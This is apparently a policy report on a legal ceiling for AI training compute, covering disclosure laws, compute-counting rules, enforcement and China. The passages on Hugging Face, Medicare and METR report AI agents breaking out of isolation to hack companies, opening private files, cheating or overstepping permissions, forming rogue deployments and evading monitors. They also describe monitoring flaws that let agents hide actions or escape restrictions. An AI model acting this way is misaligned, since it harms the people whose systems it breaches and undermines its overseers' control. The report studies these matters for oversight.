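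Counting all the compute would make a ceiling harder to get around, but it would not stop methods from improving. A company could still get more capability each year from a total of 10^27 FLOP. A legislature that wanted to hold capability steady would therefore need to both count all the compute and lower the ceiling.

### Chips that pile up

Critics of a ceiling also worry about what happens when it ends. Companies would keep buying chips to serve customers. If the law changed or an international agreement collapsed, they could use those chips for a run far larger than any before. AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff.

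Suppose a ceiling of 10^27 lasted three years, and that the largest run would otherwise have grown fivefold each year. When the ceiling ended, a company might have the chips for a run 125 times as large. With the formula and average k from Ho and colleagues, that is a gain of about 0.8 capability units, or a year and a half of normal progress in one step. Evaluators who had spent three years studying models similar to one another would then face a very different one.

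Data and better algorithms may accumulate along with chips. AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate training data during a pause for later use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, researchers working under a ceiling might find many improvements that do little at 10^27 FLOP but a great deal at 10^29. If methods do depend on scale in this way, progress would be slower while the ceiling lasted and the jump afterwards would be larger.

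This has already happened on a smaller scale, without any ceiling. In 2025, OpenAI kept its final training runs smaller than GPT-4.5's while the industry continued to build data centres, and Epoch AI said that growth in training compute could return "with a vengeance". GPT-6 Astra then used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, according to the outside estimate.

The simplest reply from defenders of a ceiling is that the larger model would arrive no earlier than it would have without the ceiling, and people would have had three more years to prepare. This is fair, but critics worry that a large step leaves less time to notice a problem at each stage. A government that kept control of the process could avoid a large step by raising the ceiling gradually. If it allowed the largest run to double every six months, a 125-fold increase would take about three and a half years.

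A gradual increase would not help if an agreement broke down. For that case, AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither side could gain by quitting and keeping its chips. Replacing or modifying chips so that they can only run models, as supporters of a hardwired pause suggest, would also leave fewer chips for a sudden large training run. Both measures are far more drastic than a high ceiling, and countries would have to agree on them in advance.

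AI Futures Project thinks the danger is smaller when one country acts alone. It expects that the US could slow down for only about a year before China caught up, whereas an international agreement might last for decades. It also proposes that companies use much of their compute for safety research in the meantime. That might leave developers better prepared for the larger models that come later, though it wouldn't reduce the number of chips.

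## How much would regulators and the public see?

A ceiling might give evaluators more time to study frontier models, but the time is of little use if they don't have access to the models. Since 2023, governments have tried to make developers disclose more about their work through rules that don't limit the size of training runs. A ceiling improves visibility only to the extent that it reveals things these rules don't.

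### Six disclosure rules

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who gets the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests | Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, with a few items for the public | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
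| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | The public; the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |
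| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Duties closely related to California's and New York's | The state and the public | Awaiting signature in June 2026; among the state laws by September |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 FLOP; stricter duties for big spenders | Publish model reports, undergo audits, report incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new under secretary of commerce | A bill in the House of Representatives |

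In June, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state rules with a federal draft and listed the Illinois bill as awaiting signature. Three months later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of all three states. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the federal bill, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could include the bill in a larger package for a vote in December.

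The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute threshold with the kind of spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million. It must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the government. A "very large" developer has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report to the government at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate.

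The under secretary could raise these thresholds, but the bill mentions no power to lower them. As training methods improve, a company could eventually match today's frontier models without qualifying as a frontier developer.

The bill does let the government stop a training run in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The order would depend on evidence about a particular model, whereas a ceiling forbids a run before any such evidence exists.

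### What developers must report about a training run

The revoked executive order required the earliest reports, since companies had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP while still planning them. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full rated speed, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not require anyone to publish these reports.

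The order hardly had time to work. Trump revoked it a few weeks before the release of Grok-3, the first known model above the threshold, though xAI had probably started the months-long training run while the order still applied.

The EU now comes closest to a register of training runs. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of the developer knowing that it will. For a planned run, the second condition is met first, because developers know roughly how long a run will take when they reserve tens of thousands of chips for it.

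The notice has to contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. A company that planned to use 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, could show this without revealing the total. But Annex XI of the Act requires developers to keep records of the compute and time they used for training, and the Commission can demand those records. European officials can therefore find out the size of a run even if the notice doesn't include it.

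The public gets much less information than regulators. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that developers must give certain documents to authorities or to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary doesn't give the number of parameters, so outsiders can't use it to calculate training compute. The Commission must also publish a list of the models that pose a systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Readers could infer from the list that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP, but not whether it was near 10^27.

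American rules focus on finished models and on how companies manage risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer releasing a new model would publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. SB 53 has a similar list, and neither list includes training compute. The FRONTIER Act's registration form would ask large developers for their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the size of their training runs. Officials could therefore learn from the register that a company had passed 10^26 FLOP, but would need another source to learn whether it had passed 10^27.

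Regulators would learn considerably more than the public about models that a company uses only internally. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to send summaries of the risks from these models to the government, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would also let a company delay its public report on a model that it supplied to customers under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, but the under secretary would receive the report immediately.

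Companies could black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the under secretary an uncensored copy. Journalists couldn't get the verification organisations' reports through a freedom-of-information request, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary of safety incidents, without company names. California's first such summary under SB 53 is due in 2027, so the law's first year has produced no official public count of incidents.

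### The EU's first year

The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that its AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It also says that most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It doesn't say how many notifications arrived or which models they concerned. Without these details, outsiders can't check the notifications against Epoch AI's list to see whether any developer failed to report.

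The law was also weak during that year, because the Commission couldn't yet demand access to a model or fine a company. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described the result in May 2026. European authorities knew very little about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, even after four or five meetings with the company. Anthropic had given a group of technology and cybersecurity companies access to Mythos, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it directly. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model.

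Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It used these powers within the month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received formal requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them three days later and describes two sets:

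- One set asked about safety and security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them in October.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked for the summaries and for an account of how the companies were following copyright law.

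A year after the duty to publish took effect, more than 30 companies had still not published the information it covers. Some may have had a legal excuse. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) notes that models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, a register of training runs would have a similar weakness, because it would contain only what companies sent in until somebody had the power to pursue those that didn't report.

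### Would a ceiling of 10^27 bind today?

Nobody outside the companies and perhaps a few governments knows how much compute frontier training runs use. OpenAI hasn't published a total for GPT-6 Astra. Even if the outside estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP were as reliable as Epoch AI's best-documented entries, the true total could plausibly be from about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27.

The hardware formula doesn't settle the matter either. William Fithian guessed that Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If OpenAI used exactly 100,000 H100s, each delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the total would be between 4.2 × 10^26 and 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's rated speed, so 100,000 of them at the same utilisation would bring the total to between about 9.6 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27. A ceiling of 10^27 would have allowed the run if it used H100s, but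 might well have forbidden it if it used B200s.

Astra may no longer be the largest model. OpenAI's perplexity graph showed an internal model ahead of its released ones, but not how much compute it took. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also describes two internal models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one is broadly similar to Mythos 5 and the other is somewhat more capable. This is more than the public usually learns about an unreleased model. Neither description helps a legislature work out which companies a ceiling would stop.

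The European Commission could ask for the missing totals, at least for models covered by the AI Act, but it has published none for the 2026 frontier models. If a legislature set a ceiling of 10^27 today, it could outlaw the next model from every leading company or from none of them.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026), almost 700 agents took part. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

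The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible.

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would not have revealed any of this. By the outside estimates, no model had exceeded that limit, and the agents did the damage after training. With a register of training runs, the government would have known that the models behind the agents existed, and might have tested their hacking skills. But it would still have had to learn about the evaluation and the faulty barriers around it. Measuring a company's total chip use wouldn't have helped much either, since 1,200 agents would be hard to notice among the millions of conversations that OpenAI's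 chips handle.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission before their incidents became public. This is the clearest success of a reporting duty recorded so far. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, but it was already in regular contact with both companies, and the law required them to report serious incidents.

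In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. A duty to report could not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI found out.

A deadline might have shortened the second delay, depending on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, which opening private files does not. The company must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report both cases within 72 hours of having good reason to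 believe they had happened. A company's lawyers could still argue that an agent that opened the wrong files was badly supervised rather than out of control. The report would go to the federal government, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn a foreign government whose files the agent had opened.

Better monitoring inside OpenAI would have made the most difference, because it could have caught the agents while they were acting. Someone outside the company would need to know how good that monitoring is, and they can't learn that from a compute figure.

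### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had studied this question a few months earlier. In the spring of 2026, it published its first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, including how their staff used AI agents.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without anybody's knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face came two months after publication.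 OpenAI had started those agents deliberately, so the attack wasn't quite what METR had described, but it did show a large group of agents cooperating in ways that their developer hadn't approved and didn't notice at the time.

METR tested abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR studied motives by collecting incidents from public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It rated each incident by how far the agent had gone beyond its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. Agents routinely cheated or overstepped their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to look as if they had finished them. METR knew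 of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken drastic steps to gain lasting power.

A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving AI, trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that a current model would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors can read the reasoning that today's models write down.

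Neither a register of training runs nor tests of a released model could have produced these findings. METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising for this kind of danger than assessing each model at release, because a company may use a model internally long before then. The exercise was limited, however, because it was voluntary and covered only four companies. Some large developers, such as xAI and the leading Chinese companies, were not included.

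### Embedded evaluators

The next step was to give outsiders a permanent place inside a company. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each tried this with one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany the researchers on site and had them work on its own laptops, which stayed in the building.

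External evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards in three weeks. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October. Another might have let OpenAI's programming agents escape their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators haven't checked.

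OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could black out sensitive parts of the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to reveal any redactions on their own, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing.

Anthropic has since agreed to better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees now have offices and company computers at Anthropic, with about the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR reviewed a version of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages the public never saw, and tried to mark where those passages had influenced its conclusions.

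Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits. An evaluator who doesn't know how many parameters a model has can't calculate its training compute from parameters and tokens, and would have to rely on records of chip use. Six people with access to nearly everything else in the company might therefore be unable to confirm a model's training compute, which is what a ceiling would limit.

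Most evaluators will see less than METR. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level will answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is starting at that level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these outside groups can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether the company's models could secretly work against it and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding looks bad. Apollo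 can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators the same access as an employee. The newsletter welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of that promise. This seems a fair reading, since OpenAI decides what the evaluators need for each project.

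Who pays the evaluators also matters. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is funding the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it free access to their models.

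All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them after an embarrassing report. The FRONTIER Act would legally require very large developers to provide access. A verification organisation could demand uncensored records and speak to staff, and would have to report anything the company withheld. Its reports would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't decide what officials read. The public might gain less, because METR's agreement with Anthropic already lets METR publish its findings directly.

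### What a ceiling would add to a reporting duty

A ceiling would mainly improve knowledge of how large the biggest training runs are. A reporting threshold usually requires only an approximate figure, but a regulator enforcing a ceiling would have to obtain exact totals and check them against records from the chips. The public would also know the maximum lawful size, which they cannot learn from any current law.

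A legislature could get most of this visibility from a better reporting rule. Each large developer could report the compute used in its biggest run on the FRONTIER Act's registration form, and the under secretary could publish the figure, perhaps rounded to protect trade secrets. Without a ceiling, developers would have less reason to lie about it and officials would have less reason to check.

A ceiling provides no new information about what models can do. Findings about capabilities came from tests, and the most revealing were those that METR ran on unreleased models. If a ceiling slowed progress, evaluators would have more time to run such tests, but they would still need permission or a law that let them test without it.

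A ceiling would do even less to show how developers behave. The incidents came to light through a victim's disclosure and the companies' own discoveries, and outsiders with access to the companies found the weaknesses in monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in during 2026 without a ceiling, under pressures that included the incidents themselves and, in OpenAI's case, a voluntary accord with the White House. This weakens the argument that a ceiling is useful because companies would offer such access in return for permission to exceed it. A ceiling might produce better terms, particularly on what evaluators may publish, but the verification duty in the FRONTIER Act aims at the same thing more directly.

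A government can require companies to report their training compute without knowing how large current runs are, but it needs to know that before it can sensibly choose a high ceiling. If the reports showed that Astra took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling of 10^27 would leave room for a run 2.5 times as large. If they showed 1.4 × 10^27, the same ceiling would already be lower than the largest existing run, and without the reports Congress wouldn't realize it was debating a cut.

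## Could a ceiling be enforced, at home and abroad?

Before inspectors can enforce a ceiling, the law has to define which computation counts toward a training run's total. Regulators and companies have written counting rules for reporting thresholds, but the rules differ enough that a run near 10^27 FLOP could be legal under one and illegal under another. Inspectors then have to check the totals that companies declare and look for undeclared runs. All of this is easier within one country than between two rival countries.

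### What belongs in the total

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for counting cost and compute. They want rules that are hard to game, that different companies and countries can apply consistently, and that don't discourage companies from reducing risks. If the compute used for safety tests counted toward a ceiling, for example, a company close to the limit could make room for more training by testing less.

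Two sets of rules are especially relevant. One comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, in Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*. The other is in the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for applying the AI Act. Both count every operation equally, whatever its precision, but they treat other parts of the work differently:

- **Failed attempts.** Both leave them out. The Commission's reasoning is that an abandoned experiment improves the final model only through what people learn from it. If the developer restarts from a saved copy, the work done before the copy still counts, because the final model contains it.
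- **Tuning.** The Commission counts all computation that directly changes the model's parameters. The Forum lists no exemption for tuning.
- **Synthetic data.** The Commission counts the computation used to write it, including samples that the developer threw away, unless the data is public. The Forum doesn't mention it.
- **The teacher in distillation.** The Commission leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, but counts what that model does to write private training data. The Forum doesn't mention this either.

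In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would leave out most synthetic data. They point out that a developer can reuse it to train other models, and that an auditor often can't tell whether a dataset contains any, let alone which model generated it.

The Commission has already changed once how its guidelines treat teacher models, the large models from which smaller ones are distilled. Casper and colleagues compared a draft of the guidelines with the Forum's rules and read the draft as counting teacher models, but the final version excludes the teacher's training. This creates a loophole in a reporting threshold, because a company can train a very large model for internal use and sell only a small one distilled from it.

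A ceiling narrows the loophole, because the teacher's own training run also has to be legal. But the loophole remains when the teacher is trained outside the law's reach. Suppose a foreign company trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and an American startup uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model on its outputs. Under the Commission's rule, the startup would be far below a ceiling of 10^27. Aguirre's rule would catch the startup, but it would also catch models distilled from lawful ones. A legislature could instead forbid companies to distil any model trained above the ceiling, and not count the compute used to train lawful teachers. Inspectors would still have to work out where the training data came from.

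### One model, five totals

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and tunes it with another 2 × 10^26, after abandoning an earlier attempt that used 10^26. Much of the training text comes from an older model of its own, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The older model has 500 billion active parameters and writes 300 trillion tokens, of which the company keeps the best tenth. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token, so the synthetic data costs

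*2 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP*

| Rule | What it counts here | Total, in FLOP | Legal under a ceiling of 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, as Heim and Koessler advised in 2024 | Pretraining | 6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, assuming synthetic data doesn't count | Pretraining and tuning | 8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| European Commission | The same, plus all the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^27 | No |
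| Aguirre | The same, plus the teacher's training | 1.6 × 10^27 | No |
| Everything the company's chips did | The same, plus the failed attempt | 1.7 × 10^27 | No |

If the Commission counted only the tokens the company kept, the total would fall to 8.3 × 10^26 and the model would be legal. The company could also make the model legal by publishing the synthetic data, but its competitors could then train on it too.

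The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That seems reasonable for a reporting threshold, but under a ceiling of 10^27, a company that honestly declared 8 × 10^26 might have used 1.04 × 10^27. If the law required the whole margin of error to stay below the ceiling, the highest total a company could declare would be about 7.7 × 10^26. The Forum's rules are stricter on this point and allow only approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

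A ceiling would also need a rule that makes somebody responsible for the combined training compute when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifying company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore take a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, tune it with another 2.5 × 10^26, and bring the total above 10^27 without taking on those duties.

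### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues would require each developer to calculate its total twice, once from the model and once from the chips. For 23 models with enough published information, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean of the two, so a run that came to 8 × 10^26 by one method and 1.12 × 10^27 by the other would count as about 9.5 × 10^26.

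This comparison can expose only large lies. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the researchers would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a company had broken the rules. A company that declared half of its real total could easily escape notice, especially if it adjusted the inputs to both formulas so that the results agreed.

Electricity use provides a third estimate. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so the 694 million H100-hours in a run of 10^27 FLOP would use up to about 490 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling. An inspector could compare that with the data centre's meter readings, but would have to separate the electricity used by the training run from the electricity used by everything else at the site.

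Records from cloud companies are more useful because they don't come from the developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that a customer's total computation is an upper bound on any single run. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days, those chips perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at the effective speed assumed throughout, so the customer can't have reached 10^27 FLOP on them.

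The cloud company would need to know what kind of work the chips did for the few customers that could have reached the ceiling. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, rented to one customer for months, suggest a large training run. Erben and colleagues think cloud companies could supply this evidence with existing technology. The legal authority is less clear, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Cloud records are weaker evidence when the developer owns its data centres or has close ties to the cloud company.

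A government would need auditors for those developers, with access to records of chip use. For this purpose, those records matter more than the internal documents most evaluators have asked for. The AI Futures Project suggests that employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors as well. Companies could eventually use cryptographic proofs to confirm facts about a training run without revealing the model. The group thinks such proofs would be hard to fake without tampering with the hardware, which it doesn't expect companies to do in their own data centres.

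Auditors don't have to watch every run if the penalties are large enough. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for compute, enforced with random audits and penalties that grow with repeated violations, so that obeying the law is cheaper than breaking it. If a company expected to gain $2 billion from an illegal run and had a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, less than the price of renting the chips for a 10^27 FLOP run. An effective ceiling would need larger fines, criminal penalties or the power to shut down the model.

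### Finding runs that nobody declared

Erben and colleagues describe most of the methods in the table. The chip register comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a plan for stopping dangerous training runs worldwide.

| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies find out who is renting large numbers of chips and why | Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering. The revoked US order of 2023 required it for some foreign customers |
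| A map of large data centres | Officials combine company announcements, reporting duties and records of large chip sales | Officials could start now with public information, but owners outside their jurisdiction may not cooperate |
| A chip register | Governments record each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and check its location after sale | Still a proposal, and it would have to include chips already sold |
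| Power and satellite monitoring | Analysts look for unusual electricity use, heat or construction | Governments have the tools, but the tools don't show what the chips are computing |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report an illegal run confidentially | EU law already protects them |
| Test scores | Officials investigate a model that performs far better than its declared compute would suggest | Possible now, but a company with unusually good methods would look guilty too |

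Whistleblowers may be the most underrated way to detect a training run above the ceiling. A run that occupies hundreds of thousands of chips for months involves engineers, data-centre staff, suppliers and accountants. To hide such a run, a company would have to mislead or silence many of them, and some could move to a competitor at any time.

The other methods also work better for large runs. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take 290,000 H100s, which draw roughly 200 megawatts at full power and would cost $8.7 billion at $30,000 each. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 290 of them over the same period, at a cost of $8.7 million, and many ordinary commercial buildings could supply the 200 kilowatts they draw. Thousands of buyers could make the smaller purchase without attracting attention. Detection will also get harder under a fixed ceiling as chips improve, because each new generation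 can complete the same run with fewer chips and less electricity.

### Training in several places at once

Developers have usually kept a training run in one place because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data. Some can now spread a run over several data centres, and researchers are developing methods that require less communication between sites. Ten sites drawing 20 megawatts each would be much less conspicuous than one site drawing 200 megawatts.

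Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so chip registers, sales records and the company's accounts would still show something unusual. But a rule that required reports only from very large sites could miss the run. The law would have to apply to the total number of chips a company controls, including those it rents. If the sites were in several countries, each government might have only some of the records.

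Splitting a training run among several sites matters less for a high ceiling than for a low one. A company that divided 290,000 chips among ten sites would have 29,000 at each, which on MIRI's judgement would probably be relatively easy to find. A run of 10^24 FLOP split the same way would need only 29 chips at each site, which would be much harder to find.

### Limits built into chips

A chip could also help to enforce the ceiling itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues list several designs:

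- A cap would stop a chip or cluster after a certain amount of computation.
- With offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly entered a new code from the authority.
- In a fixed set, chips could exchange data quickly only within a small group.
- Model locking would restrict which models a chip can run.

A cap on each chip's computation wouldn't be enough, because an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days whether it is working on an illegal run with 290,000 others or answering customers' questions. The authority would need to know which chips are working together, or limit how they can be connected. Fixed sets do the latter, but they would become less effective if developers learned to train with slower connections.

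None of this is ready for a ceiling that takes effect soon. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that the hardware mechanisms in particular need more research and investment. Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a system that has chips log their activity for inspectors, because the technology doesn't exist yet and nearly every government and chip maker would have to take part. Chips that companies already own would also have to be modified to get any new features.

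A national ceiling on a few well-known companies probably doesn't need such chips. Auditors, cloud records and whistleblowers could reveal a run several times over the limit, though it would be hard to prove that a company had exceeded it by 20%. Limits built into chips would be more useful between governments that don't trust each other's auditors.

### How far behind is China?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using methods discovered in the US, and a halt would leave them with less to copy.

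In an independent comparison from around the start of 2026, Epoch AI found a similar lag, with Chinese models trailing the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The true lag may be longer if Chinese developers trained their models with the tests in mind.

China would catch up more slowly under a high ceiling than under a halt, because American companies could keep improving their methods. At Ho and colleagues' usual rate of 0.55 capability units a year, an American lead of four to eight months is worth about 0.18 to 0.37 units. If China continued at that rate while the US slowed to 0.3, the rate without growth in training compute, China would gain 0.25 units a year on the US and catch up in about 9 to 18 months. If the US halted completely, China would catch up in four to eight months by the same calculation.

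These numbers are based on the assumptions that Chinese companies could get enough chips for runs above 10^27 FLOP and didn't need to copy American models. Both assumptions favour China, so the real delay could be longer.

### What a national ceiling could buy

The extra time would be valuable only if the US used it. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could increase the American lead if companies improved their security in the meantime. Companies currently can't protect their models against a determined government, so if one raced to build a much more capable model, China might soon have it too.

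A national ceiling could also make an international agreement easier to reach. Inspectors would gain experience, and China might adopt a similar limit because it faces some of the same dangers. If China raced ahead instead, the US could lift its ceiling. The group sees this option as a safeguard against losing the lead, but it also means the ceiling could be lifted just as both countries were close to building the most dangerous systems.

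An American ceiling would have to apply to companies wherever they train, because one that covered only data centres in the US would encourage them to build their largest ones elsewhere. Aguirre's plan avoids this by covering companies that do business in the US or use American-made chips, but enforcing it would require help from the countries where the chips are.

A national ceiling would reveal little about Chinese training runs, so American officials would have to use intelligence and test scores to judge when to lift it.

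### What an agreement would need

Each country would have to trust the other's totals, which is harder than trusting a company's because a government controls its own data centres, police and courts. It could tamper with measuring equipment or interfere with chips before they are installed, and its employees might have nobody safe to report to. The AI Futures Project therefore wants stronger tools for an international agreement than for domestic law.

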